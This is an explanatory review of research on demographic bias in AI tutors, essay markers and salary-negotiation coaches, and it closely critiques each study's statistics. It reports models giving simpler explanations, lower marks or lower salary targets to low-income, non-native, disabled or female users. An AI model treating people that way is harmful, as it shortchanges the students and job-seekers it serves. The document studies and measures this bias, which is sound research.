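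The researchers tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, and Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model. The models explained competition maths problems and questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. Of 925 comparisons between groups, 146 were significant after correction for the number of tests. For each pair of groups, the table shows how many grade levels higher, by the same readability formulas, the explanations of the entrance exam questions were for the first group.

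| Students compared | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| India: high income, low income | 0.43 | 1.35 |
| India: big city, rural area | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| India: taught in English, taught in Hindi or a regional language | Not significant | 0.63 |
| India: not disabled, disabled | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| India: General category, Scheduled Castes | Not significant | Not significant |
| US: high income, low income | 0.65 | 1.58 |
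| US: Ivy League, community college | 0.47 | 1.13 |
| US: not disabled, disabled | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| US: White, Black | Not significant | 0.34 |

Income had the most consistent effect. Every model wrote simpler explanations for low-income students in at least one test, although GPT-OSS 20B did so significantly in only one. Most gaps were under one grade level, compared with about three between the explanations for teenagers and college students in Weissburg and colleagues' study. Type of college had a similar but usually smaller effect. In India, the models tended to write more complex explanations for students at the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's most selective engineering colleges, than for students at state government colleges.

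Caste and race mostly made no significant difference. One of the few exceptions for caste went against the social hierarchy. GPT-4o's explanations of maths problems were slightly more complex for students from the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes, than for those from the General category. For race, only Qwen showed significant gaps, and only on the entrance questions.

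The result for caste may partly reflect how the prompts described it. A typical profile began "General from IIT from Metro area", without indicating that "General" referred to caste. The other categories appeared mostly as abbreviations, such as "SC" for Scheduled Castes. A model that did not process these terms as caste labels would be unlikely to show a caste bias. Using surnames or stating the student's caste plainly would make a better test.

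Gupta and colleagues make a stronger claim about the medium of instruction than their detailed results support. They describe it as the largest effect in the study and report that the most complex explanations all went to students taught in English. However, their list of the highest-scoring explanations includes several for students taught in Hindi or a regional language. Qwen's gap between students taught in English and those taught in an Indian language is less than half its gap for income, and neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini shows a significant gap by medium of instruction. The safer conclusion is that some models write more simply for students taught in an Indian language, even though every question was in English.

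The American results also warrant caution because some groups in the sample were very small. Of the 100 invented students, 66 attended Ivy League universities and 83 lived in rural areas, while only eight lived in cities and six attended private colleges outside the Ivy League. When a group has so few profiles, a gap between it and other groups can easily come from the profiles' other characteristics. Each profile also produced 50 explanations of entrance questions, and the significance tests treated these as separate observations, so the results are less certain than the reported p-values imply.

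### What a lower grade level means

Gupta and colleagues don't assume that a simpler explanation is worse, and their main example shows why. Qwen explained the same circuit problem to a wealthy, big-city student at an Indian Institute of Technology and to a disabled, low-income, rural student at a state college. The first explanation scored at grade 18.7 and went almost straight to the calculation. The second scored at grade 8.4 and began by explaining what a lamp and a capacitor do. Because the researchers limited the length of the answers, the second explanation ran out of space before it reached the more advanced steps.

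The rural student had passed the same kind of courses as the privileged student and could reasonably feel patronised. The two explanations score ten grades apart on the readability formulas, yet both contain the same mistake. The supply provides 200 volts and the lamp uses 100, and in each case Qwen subtracts one from the other to get 100 volts across the capacitor. The lamp and capacitor voltages peak at different times, so they combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle, with the supply voltage as the longest side. The correct figure is √(200² − 100²), or about 173 volts.

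The formulas are also unreliable for mathematical writing, because equations have no words or sentences in the usual sense. GPT-4o-mini's explanations of maths problems to American students scored from grade 1.1 to grade 31.8. Averaging over thousands of answers reduces this noise, but it would not remove an error that affected one group more than another. This could happen if a model used more equations with students it classed as advanced.

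### How disadvantages combine

Gupta and colleagues argue that disadvantages compound, so a student with two loses more than the two separate losses added together. To test this, they had GPT-4o-mini explain entrance questions to Indian students with many combinations of characteristics. These are the average grade levels for income and disability.

| | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 11.33 | 10.70 |
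| Low income | 10.65 | 9.87 |

Among students without a disability, low income lowers the grade level of the explanations by 0.68. Among high-income students, disability lowers it by 0.63. If the two effects added up, a student with a low income and a disability would get explanations 1.31 grades below those for a student with neither. The actual difference is 1.46. The extra 0.15 is smaller than its standard error of about 0.17, so chance could easily explain it.

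For income and type of college, the combined loss is slightly less than the sum of the separate losses. High-income students lose 0.38 grades if they attend a state college instead of an Indian Institute of Technology, and students at one of the institutes lose 0.92 if they have a low income. These add up to 1.30, but the difference between high-income students at the institutes and low-income students at state colleges is 1.15. The evidence for compounding from disability seems mixed. The loss from disability was largest for students from the Scheduled Tribes, at 1.06 grades, and smallest for students from the Scheduled Castes, at 0.54, though both groups are severely disadvantaged.

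In these figures, the effects of separate disadvantages seem to add together rather than compound. Testing combinations is still useful, because an audit of income alone would miss about half the gap that a poor, disabled student faces. Attending an elite university doesn't cancel the other disadvantages. The gap between high- and low-income students was largest at the Indian Institutes of Technology, whose students have all passed one of the hardest entrance exams in the world.

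The study's headline figure, a gap of 2.55 grade levels between the most privileged and the most marginalised profiles, is much less certain than the averages above. The five characteristics have 288 possible combinations, so the 3,444 explanations in this test average about 12 per combination. Individual explanations vary by about two grades, so the difference between two such small groups could be off by more than a grade in either direction.

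### Where the three audits agree and conflict

In all three audits, models treated labels as information about what a student could handle, and the instructions encouraged this. Tan and colleagues asked for comments that would meet the student's needs, Weissburg and colleagues asked the model to rely on "your estimation of their abilities", and Gupta and colleagues asked for an explanation that suited the student's background. A human teacher told to personalise a lesson, knowing only that it was for a "low-income student", might also fall back on a stereotype. The two audits of explanations are therefore most relevant to a first session, before a tutor has seen any of the student's work. Tan and colleagues' result is harder to excuse, because the models had a whole essay by the student and the label still changed their comments.

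Tan and colleagues found that racial labels produced some of the largest relative changes, while the other two audits found that race had little effect on difficulty. Both findings can be true, because a model can discuss a Black student's experience and a White student's evidence in sentences of the same length, which a readability formula would score alike. An auditor who measured only reading level would conclude that the model was nearly fair on race and could miss the change in what it taught.

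Models usually wrote simpler explanations for disabled students, but GPT-OSS 20B tended to write slightly more complex ones, and so did Qwen for Indian students on the entrance questions. The word "disabled" is also a poor guide to what a student needs, because a student with dyslexia might welcome shorter sentences but using a wheelchair creates no need for them. None of the audits showed whether simpler explanations helped, because no students read the explanations.

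Gupta and colleagues also argue that students can't escape the bias by changing models, because all four have similar patterns. This is broadly right for income, but when two models chose a difficulty level for the same student and subject, they agreed only a little more often than they would by chance. So a particular student might well get a harder explanation from one model than from another, even if both favour richer students on average.

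### Newer models

Most of the models in these audits date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since replaced them several times, but classroom products can keep using old models. Sparks notes that Tan and colleagues did not test the newest models of June 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.8, but that school products including MagicSchool commonly use the models they did test.

The closest thing to a retest is *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025), which covers only gender. The researchers had six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, comment on 600 student essays. In one experiment, the instructions described the writer as John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed one. The researchers then used another model to convert each set of comments into a list of 3,072 numbers, designed so that texts with similar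 meanings get similar numbers, and measured how far apart the lists were.

The writer's gender had a large effect on comments from a small Llama 3 model (effect size 1.12), a medium effect on those from GPT-4o mini (0.58) and a small effect on those from GPT-5 mini (0.20). Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no significant difference. The drop from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini is encouraging, but it is only one comparison, and the type of school changed along with the writer's gender.

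In a second experiment, Du and colleagues left out any description of the writer and swapped gendered words in the essay, so that a boy who dreams of being a cowboy became a girl who dreams of being a cowgirl. Changing male words to female ones made a significant difference to the comments from all six models, but the reverse change made no significant difference, which the researchers call surprising. To check for random variation, they had the models comment twice on unchanged essays and found almost no difference beyond chance. But the swapped words usually describe people in the essay, so this experiment is weak evidence of how a model treats the writer.

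A distance between two sets of comments also can't show which set is better. Du and colleagues read the comments and counted phrases in them, and found more suggestions that left the choice to the student when the cues were male, and more commands when they were female. Tan and colleagues' lists suggest the opposite, since "consider" and "may" were more common for students labelled female. The two studies used different models, essays and cues, so it remains unsettled which sex gets more respectful comments.

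No published study appears to have repeated these tests for race, income or disability on the newest models. Repeating them would not be difficult, because the essays Tan and colleagues used are public and the labels are one sentence long.

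## Tutoring conversations and marking

A tutor makes many more decisions in a lesson than in a single explanation. Each time the pupil says something, the tutor has to notice any mistake, decide how bluntly to correct it, and choose whether to give a hint or the answer. The tutor also estimates what the pupil can do, which affects the next exercise. A bias in any of these decisions could matter a good deal over a term.

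### Five tutors and one simulated pupil

Zhao and colleagues built EduFair-Bench to audit whole conversations. They collected 907 maths questions, 500 physics questions and 500 chemistry questions, and had five models teach them to the same simulated pupil, for up to ten turns each. In the main test, the tutor's instructions included one fact about the pupil: gender, family income (low, middle or high), whether the pupil's first language was English, or whether the pupil was an immigrant. That makes nine descriptions in all. An LLM judge then decided, for each of the tutor's turns, whether the tutor had

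- recognised the pupil's mistake,
- given away the answer,
- guided the pupil with a smaller question,
- left the pupil with a definite task, and
- softened the correction.

The table shows |r|, the size of the gap between groups regardless of which group it favours, averaged over the five behaviours and three subjects. The number in most model names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column is the average |r| that an unbiased tutor would produce by chance if no pairs of conversations tied.

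| Tutor | Gender | Income | First language | Immigration | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| TutorRL-7B | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

GPT-5-mini has a higher chance level because the researchers ran it on only 30% of the questions to save money, so some of its apparent unfairness comes from the smaller sample.

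LLaMA-3.1-8B was the most consistent tutor. Qwen2.5-7B and TutorRL-7B are smaller and had larger gaps, so these results give no reason to think that small models are fairer, although the paper's abstract describes the most consistent model as the smallest. A consistent tutor can still teach badly, since one that missed every pupil's mistakes would have no gap. The paper's tables give the gaps but don't show how well each tutor taught.

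The largest gap was for DeepSeek-R1-70B in physics, where changing the pupil's first language produced an average |r| of 0.281. Nearly half of that came from one behaviour, recognising mistakes, for which r was −0.632. When the differences between paired conversations are ranked by size, this r means that about 82% of the total rank favours one language group. The paper doesn't state which group it subtracted from which, so it is unclear whether the tutor caught more mistakes by native English speakers or by other pupils. The group whose mistakes it caught less often also got more guiding questions and more definite tasks, so it is also unclear which group had the better lesson. In chemistry, the gap in guidance went the other way.

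Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and immigration matter more than gender and income. The largest individual gaps fit this conclusion, but the overall ranking depends heavily on DeepSeek. Averaged over all five tutors, first language ranks highest (0.120), followed by income (0.102), immigration (0.097) and gender (0.084). Without DeepSeek, first language and income tie at 0.106 and immigration drops to last.

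### How much of this is chance

Each score is a share of at most ten turns, so many pairs of conversations probably tied, which would raise the figure an unbiased tutor would get by chance. If four in five of the 500 physics pairs tied, for example, that figure would average about 0.09. About half of the figures in the table are no higher than that. DeepSeek's 0.281 is about three times as high, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

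The printed confidence intervals look wrong. An r of 0.110 has the same interval, from −0.034 to 0.253, for DeepSeek in maths (907 questions) and for GPT-5-mini in physics (150 questions). If ties were equally common in both, real resampling would give an interval about two and a half times as wide for the smaller sample. The printed intervals appear to follow a formula, extending 0.10 + 0.4 × |r| on either side of r, up to a maximum of 0.28. Such an interval excludes zero whenever |r| is above about 0.167, however many questions there were, so it can't show whether a correlation is due to chance. The researchers have released their data, and recalculating the intervals would be the first thing to do with it.

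### Names and mismatched genders

In a second test, the tutor was given only the pupil's name, which was Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon. The gaps averaged about 0.07 in maths and chemistry and 0.14 in physics. They were usually largest when the two names differed in both gender and ethnicity. LLaMA-3.1-8B had been very consistent with explicit labels, but it had the largest gap in this test, at 0.205 in physics.

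The test used only one name for each combination of gender and ethnicity, so the gaps may come from those particular names rather than from gender or ethnicity. LLaMA-3.1-8B also played the pupil throughout the study, and the name reached that model whenever the tutor used it. The simulated pupil may then have behaved differently as "Wei" than as "Michael", and the tutor may have responded to that difference.

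In a third test, Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the tutor's contribution to the bias from the simulated pupil's. They told the pupil its gender but sometimes told the tutor the wrong one. The gap between male and female pupils was larger when the tutor was misinformed in 11 of 15 combinations of tutor and subject. For Qwen2.5-7B in maths, it rose from 0.073 to 0.238. The researchers take this as evidence that the tutor's response to gender is a major source of the bias.

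The result, if real, suggests instead that the tutor and the simulated pupil both responded to gender, in opposite directions. Suppose that telling the tutor the pupil is female changes a score by t, and telling the simulated pupil it is female changes the score by s. Female and male pupils then differ by s + t if both have the same information, and by s − t if the tutor's information is always wrong. The gap can be larger with wrong information only if s and t have opposite signs. The test doesn't show whether the tutor or the simulated pupil responded more. The result may also be due to chance, since a fair coin would come up heads at least 11 times in 15 about 6% of the time.

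### What training for teaching skill changed

TutorRL-7B is Qwen2.5-7B with extra training in how to teach, so comparing the two shows what that training did. The training used reinforcement learning. As the model practised, an automatic grader rewarded good behaviour, such as guiding the pupil and withholding the answer, and the model was adjusted to make that behaviour more likely.

The gaps for income and immigration shrank in all three subjects. The gap for first language grew in all three, for example from 0.069 to 0.144 in maths. Among the five behaviours, the gap in giving away answers fell from 0.121 to 0.045 in chemistry, and the gap in softening corrections fell from 0.294 to 0.163 in physics. The gap in recognising mistakes rose in maths and physics but fell in chemistry.

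Zhao and colleagues describe this as redistributing bias rather than removing it. That seems fair, although the overall average did fall, from 0.113 to 0.095. A reward for good teaching in general does not reward treating groups equally. It may still narrow a gap, because a tutor that has learned to withhold answers from everyone is less able to withhold them unequally. But it will widen a gap if the model improves more with some pupils than with others. This was one training run on one model, so another run might affect different gaps.

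### Marking maths

Maths should be the easiest subject to mark fairly. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026), a study from the American Educational Research Association's annual meeting, tested whether models mark it fairly. The researcher wrote two versions of the same maths work. One mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras. Each had four correct answers out of six, so each deserved 67%. Eight models marked each version 30 times.

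| Model | Poorer version minus richer version |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 points |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 3, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano | 0 |

The five models with no gap still marked poorly. They gave both pupils full marks every time and did not correct the two wrong answers in the work.

The gap for Gemini 2.0 Flash is large, but it could come from a single question. If the six questions carried equal marks, each was worth 16.7 points, so marking one extra answer wrong in about 60% of runs would lower the average by 10 points. The study's printed example may include that question, because the richer pupil's answer is $23.03, while the poorer pupil's identical calculation ends in $23.0. If the models saw that version too, marking it wrong would be strict but defensible. Thirty repetitions show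 that a model treats these two sheets differently, but it would take many more pairs of sheets to establish a bias between richer and poorer pupils.

UPchieve's *Investigating Racial Bias in AI-Powered Math Assessments* used real pupils. UPchieve, an American non-profit whose volunteers tutor low-income students online, wanted to know whether a model could estimate a student's ability from a session transcript. It had 66 sessions from students who had taken a standardised maths test within a week of the session. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both now old, estimated the test score from each transcript. UPchieve then checked whether the errors differed by race.

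The study found no significant difference, but its test was very weak. The published statistics imply that it compared only about 46 sessions across five racial groups. With nine students in each group, two groups would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations, a very large gap, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Both models' estimates were least favourable to Asian students, relative to White students, but this could easily be chance.

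UPchieve also planned to test for dialect bias by having models rewrite the transcripts in African American English and Mexican Spanglish. The models instead produced outdated stereotypes of Black speech and ordinary Spanish, so UPchieve abandoned the test and has no evidence either way about dialect bias.

The models' reasons for their scores were more informative. The models tended to accept students' claims that they were bad at maths, whether or not the claims were true. In Digital Promise's *How Three Organizations Are Using GenAI to Advance Equity*, UPchieve's head of product, Chris Shaw, suggests that this could explain the low estimates for Asian students, if their families value modesty. His explanation is speculative, and the gap may not exist, but accepting such claims would hurt any student who lacks confidence. The models also pulled scores towards the middle, which made it harder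 to spot the students who needed extra help or harder work.

### Marking essays by race

Scores that bunch in the middle can look like racial bias. In 2024, researchers at the Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, had GPT-4o mark more than 13,000 essays. *Study finds anti-Asian racial bias in AI grading* (General, 2024) reports that the model gave an average of 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human markers. For Asian American students, the averages were 3.2 and 4.3, a gap of 1.1 points compared with 0.9 for students overall.

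That disadvantages those students, but the model may not have responded to their race. Human markers had put Asian American students 0.6 points above the average. If GPT-4o marked everyone more strictly and also shrank every difference between scores by a third, their lead would fall to 0.4 points, which is what happened. Any group of strong writers would lose out in the same way.

*Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* (Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues, 2025) found this bunching when GPT-4o marked about 5,200 essays by American pupils. GPT-4o gave more 3s and 4s than human markers did and no 6s, the top mark. It had been told that only 0.61% of essays earn a 6, so it missed about 30. Its average for each group of students was close to the human average. It scored Black students 0.71 standard deviations below Asian and Pacific Islander students, but the human marks had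 a gap in the same direction. The study is good evidence that GPT-4o added little racial bias of its own to these average marks, but if the human marks were biased, GPT-4o's similar averages would be biased too.

Huang and Wilson (2025) tested three language models and an older automatic marking system on 541 essays by pupils in grades 3 and 4. The language models produced disparities for English learners, but smaller ones than the older system did.

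### Marking essays by first language

The largest recent study of first-language bias is Gayed's *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026). He trained Google's open model Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays, then had it mark 12,100 others from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Speakers of each of 11 languages wrote 1,100 of these essays, which ETS's human markers had already sorted into low, medium and high bands.

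Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a five-point scale, the difference was about 0.2 points for low-band essays and about 0.3 for the rest, which was enough to change the band some essays received. Of the essays that human markers had put in the high band, the model put 86% of those by German speakers in the same band, but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

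Chinese speakers wrote more of the 480 training essays than any other group, yet the model still marked them down, so the mix of languages in the training essays doesn't explain the gap. Gayed suggests that the model may penalise features of writing that come from East Asian languages, or that the European essays may be better within each band, since a band covers a wide range of quality.

A third possibility is that the model scored German speakers' essays higher than Japanese speakers' in every band because human marks are partly luck. German speakers usually do well on this test, with 61% in the high band compared with 17% of Japanese speakers, so a German speaker's essay in the low band is more likely to be a decent one that got an unlucky mark. Even a perfectly accurate marker would then score German speakers' essays higher in every band. Having people re-mark a sample of the essays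 would help to settle the question.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by changing the wording of answers but keeping their content. They wrote 20 answers in each of three subjects, then made versions with grammar mistakes, informal language or phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They told two models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to ignore style and give each answer a mark out of ten for content alone.

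| Change to the essay | Points lost, Llama 3.3 | Points lost, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar mistakes | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In maths and programming, the same changes lowered marks much less. The only statistically significant drop was 0.40 points, when Qwen marked maths answers with non-native phrasing. The difference makes sense, because the quality of an argument is harder to separate from its wording than the correctness of a maths answer. The essays are few and artificial, and the researchers didn't have teachers mark the altered versions, so human markers might also mark them down. Still, this is the clearest evidence that non-native phrasing itself can lower a student's marks.

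A model could also infer students' demographics from their writing and penalise them for it. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o guess whether the writers of 5,592 school essays were native English speakers. Its guesses were right about 82% of the time. Always guessing "native" would have been right about 90% of the time, and GPT-4o beat that approach on only one of the six essay topics. Its marks for non-native writers were further from the human marks when it had correctly identified them as non-native. But essays with more non-native features are easier to identify and may also be harder to mark, so the guess may not have caused the larger gap.

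### From a mark to the next lesson

UPchieve has since launched Progress Reports, a feature that rates a student's performance in a tutoring session and recommends what to practise in the next one. In a system like this, a biased rating affects what the student is taught.

How long the effect lasts depends on where the bias enters. Suppose Carlos can do grade 8 work, and the tutor updates its estimate of his level after each lesson:

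new estimate = old estimate + 0.3 × (level he seemed to show − old estimate)

One tutor starts a student at grade 7 because of a stereotype, but marks his work accurately. Another starts him at the right level but always marks his work one grade too low, perhaps because of how he phrases his answers.

| Lessons completed | Biased start, accurate marking | Accurate start, biased marking |
|---|---|---|
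| 0 | 7.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 7.30 | 7.70 |
| 3 | 7.66 | 7.34 |
| 5 | 7.83 | 7.17 |
| 10 | 7.97 | 7.03 |

The first tutor's mistake shrinks as evidence accumulates. The second tutor's estimate settles at a full grade too low, and more lessons increase its confidence in that estimate. This is a reason to worry more about biased marking than a biased first guess, even if the first guess looks worse in an audit.

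The example understates the problem with the first tutor, because it assumes that Carlos can show grade 8 ability while doing grade 7 exercises. If he gets every easy exercise right, this shows only that he can do easy exercises. He also misses the harder material, so the low estimate may gradually become true, and a later test would seem to confirm it. None of these marking studies followed students into their next lesson, so nobody knows how large this effect is in practice.

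A tutor can limit the damage by occasionally setting a harder exercise than its estimate suggests, and by giving more weight to whether answers are correct than to how the student talks about them. Jadhav and colleagues' results suggest that this would work better in maths than in essay writing, where there is often no correct answer to check.

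## Career and negotiation coaching

A biased career coach may misjudge what a client wants, whereas bias in a tutor usually affects its estimate of a pupil's ability. Suppose a woman asks how to negotiate a job offer, and the coach infers her goals from her gender, putting parental leave near the top of her list although she has never mentioned children. The bias is hard to notice because parental leave is a sensible thing to negotiate, there is no correct order of priorities to check the list against, and she can't see the list that a man with the same offer would get.

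*ACE* (Shea, Kallala and colleagues, 2024) describes a negotiation coach built on GPT-4. The coach asks users for their target price, bargains with them over a used car and points out their mistakes. In a trial with 374 people, those who got its feedback improved more than those who got none. The researchers hope such tools will help women and minorities, who often lack access to this training. The coach checks a buyer's target with a fixed formula, so it gives two buyers with the same budget the same verdict. A general chatbot has no such formula when someone asks what salary to aim for, and a name or pronoun can affect the number it gives.

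### Lower targets for women

In the first of two experiments, Born and colleagues used 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on what professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses. The invented client was a woman or a man, aged 35 or 45, working in marketing, IT management or consulting. The recommended salary was higher for men in all six combinations of age and job, by $2,408 on average.

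For the second experiment, the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and sent 20,000 requests to each of four models. Only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the client's gender. All four models recommended higher targets for men. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915. The average gap was $5,820, which implies that the gaps for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about $2,900. Without Claude, the average would be about $2,500, close to the result of the first experiment. So the direction of the bias is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the model.

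An earlier audit found a smaller gap in the same direction. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) sent four older versions of ChatGPT 395,200 requests for salary advice about a graduate joining Google. When the graduate asked for advice, every version recommended $783 to $1,324 more for "he/him" than for "she/her", or about 1% of the salary. Other details made a far larger difference, such as whether the graduate or the employer was asking. On average, GPT-4 advised the graduate to ask for nearly $23,000 more than it advised the employer to offer.

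The gap may disappear or reverse when the cue is subtler. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, took real people's conversations with chatbots and added the same salary questions to the end of each. Llama 3 recommended slightly higher salaries to women than to men. The differences by gender and ethnicity were small, the largest just over $400. This may be because models rarely infer a user's race from earlier conversations, as Tonneau and colleagues found, and the same may be true of gender.

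The topic of a question can also be a cue. In *DAIQ* (2025), models guessed people's gender from their questions alone, and tended to attribute caregiving questions to women and technical ones to men. A father who asks about leaving work early to collect his children might therefore get advice the model would normally give to a mother.

### Different priorities

The two experiments by Born and colleagues also covered what else clients should negotiate. In the open-ended advice, standard items such as health insurance and pensions came up about equally often for both sexes. But 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89% of mentions of client engagement were in advice to men.

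In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 employment terms by importance. The researchers report the differences as odds ratios, and a ratio above 1 means that a term tended to rank higher for women. The last column of the table converts each ratio into the chance that a term is in the top half of a woman's list if it has an even chance of being in the top half of a man's. This conversion assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every point in the ranking.

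| Employment term | Odds ratio | Chance of being in the top half for women |
|---|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 | 70% |
| Parental leave | 2.26 | 69% |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 | 62% |
| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 | 60% |
| Salary increases | 0.75 | 43% |
| Severance packages | 0.73 | 42% |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 | 39% |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 | 38% |

Rankings differed significantly by gender for 24 of the 25 terms, but with 80,000 rankings even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. Moving one term up the list also pushes others down, so salary increases may rank lower for women partly because remote work ranks higher.

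To find out whether these differences followed a stereotype, the researchers had 500 American adults rate each term from −10 (strongly associated with the traditional breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with the traditional caregiver). They compared these ratings with how much more important the models had made each term for men than for women. The rank correlation was −0.71, meaning that the more people associated a term with caregiving, the less importance the models tended to give it for men relative to women.

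If the two orders were unrelated, a correlation across 25 terms would typically fall within about 0.2 of zero, so −0.71 is very unlikely to be chance. The people rated the terms, not the models' advice, so the match is good evidence that the models' differences follow a widely shared idea of men's and women's roles. Random quirks in how a model responds to particular names would be unlikely to match that idea.

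The correlation can't show where a model learned the association. Pretraining text that often mentions mothers alongside flexible hours would produce this pattern, as would text that accurately reports surveys of job preferences, or post-training in which human graders preferred advice that matched their own view of what women want. All four models showed the pattern, but that doesn't identify the source either, because they may have learned from much of the same text and their developers may have used similar post-training.

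The clients in these experiments said nothing about their families or preferences, so the models had to make many assumptions. Many real clients would say more, which might shrink the differences.

### From a lower target to lower pay

The best evidence on whether a target salary affects what a client is paid comes from Hired.com, a recruitment site for engineers where candidates had to state the salary they wanted before firms made bids. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Roussille (2024) analysed more than 110,000 candidates and found that women asked for 2.9% less than men with similar résumés. Firms' first bids to women were 2.2% lower, and final offers were 1.4% lower. The remaining gap disappeared when Roussille also controlled for the requested salary.

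The gap in final offers was therefore about half the gap in requests. Suppose that half of the difference in an AI coach's targets also survives the negotiation, and that everyone then gets a 3% raise each year. The difference in pay in year n is

first-year difference × 1.03ⁿ⁻¹

| Difference in target | First-year pay | Tenth-year pay | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,594 (Llama 3.3 70B) | $797 | $1,040 | $9,137 |
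| $15,915 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | $7,958 | $10,383 | $91,224 |

The woman's pay stays the same percentage below the man's, but the difference in dollars grows because each raise is a percentage of a larger amount. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the difference stays constant after inflation, but she still loses that amount every year because of a single number in her first negotiation.

This calculation assumes that clients do what the coach suggests. Born and colleagues cite decades of research showing that expectations before a negotiation affect its outcome, but they didn't test whether people follow the AI's advice.

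### Real pay and real backlash

A coach that bases a woman's salary target on existing pay gaps helps to preserve them. The lower target could be defended as realistic, since women do earn less, but a client who asks what to aim for isn't asking what women usually get.

There is also some evidence that models don't simply copy real pay gaps. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared official American pay figures with the salaries that four models gave to invented workers. The median gap within occupations was about $7,000 in men's favour in the official figures and zero for all four models. Those were different models doing a different task, so copying real pay gaps could still explain the bias in salary advice. The ChatGPT audit provides more direct evidence. When Geiger and colleagues wrote as the employer, none of the four versions showed a difference between "he" and "she" that met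 their strict threshold for significance. If the models had been predicting lower market pay for women, the gap should have appeared on both sides of the negotiation.

However, some models give lower salary estimates for women when judging them for employers. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries from male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model's estimates averaged 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Part of the gap came from adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimates of three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but of only one when they acted as a senior expert.

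Another defence is that women may value flexible hours more than men do, on average, but this average is weak evidence of what a particular client wants. Preferences can also depend on what people know. Born and colleagues cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms differed less when the long-term loss of pay was made clear. A coach that recommends reduced hours to suit a client's preference may therefore strengthen that preference if it doesn't mention the lost pay.

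Geiger and colleagues note that women and minorities often negotiate less aggressively because people discriminate against them when they push harder. If a high request could lead an employer to withdraw a woman's offer, a cautious target might be good advice, even though such advice helps keep women asking for less.

Evidence from Hired.com suggests that the risk is not universal. According to Roussille's dissertation, *Essays in Labor and Gender Economics*, women got slightly more bids than men with similar résumés and were just as likely to get a final offer after an interview. But those women had asked for less, so this doesn't show what happens when women ask for as much as men. A 2018 change to the site provided a better test by filling in the requested salary box, previously empty, with the median for similar candidates for some users. Roussille found that the gaps in requests, bids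 and final offers closed, and that women did not get fewer bids or offers as a result.

These engineers stated a figure on a website, and a manager may react differently to a woman who asks for more in person. Where backlash is a real risk, the coach should explain it and perhaps suggest a tactful way to ask, so that the client can decide for herself. If the coach just gives her a lower number, she can't know that it has allowed for backlash, or that it would have given a man a higher one.

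### Why some tests find little bias

An auditor who tests the wrong task could easily miss these biases. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) gave several models three tasks and compared the results for people of different sexes, ethnicities and migration backgrounds.

1. The models answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and law while playing a person from one of the groups. Only 5 of 720 comparisons between groups were significant, and only 2 remained so after correction for the number of tests.
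2. The models marked a user's answer as right or wrong. The significant differences all went the same way, with the models more likely to accept an answer from a woman than from a man, even when it was wrong.
3. The models suggested an opening salary request for a job in Denver. Of 400 comparisons, 111 were significant, when about 20 would be by chance. Women often got much lower figures than men.

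The researchers conclude that salary advice is a more revealing test of bias than knowledge questions. They are probably right, but their comparison exaggerates the difference. The model played the person in the knowledge task but advised the person as a user in the salary task. The knowledge test was also less sensitive. Each comparison used 100 questions, and if two versions of a model differed on ten of them, one would have to be right on at least nine of those ten for the difference to be statistically significant. Salaries can vary by any amount, so 30 repetitions may be enough to detect a small gap.

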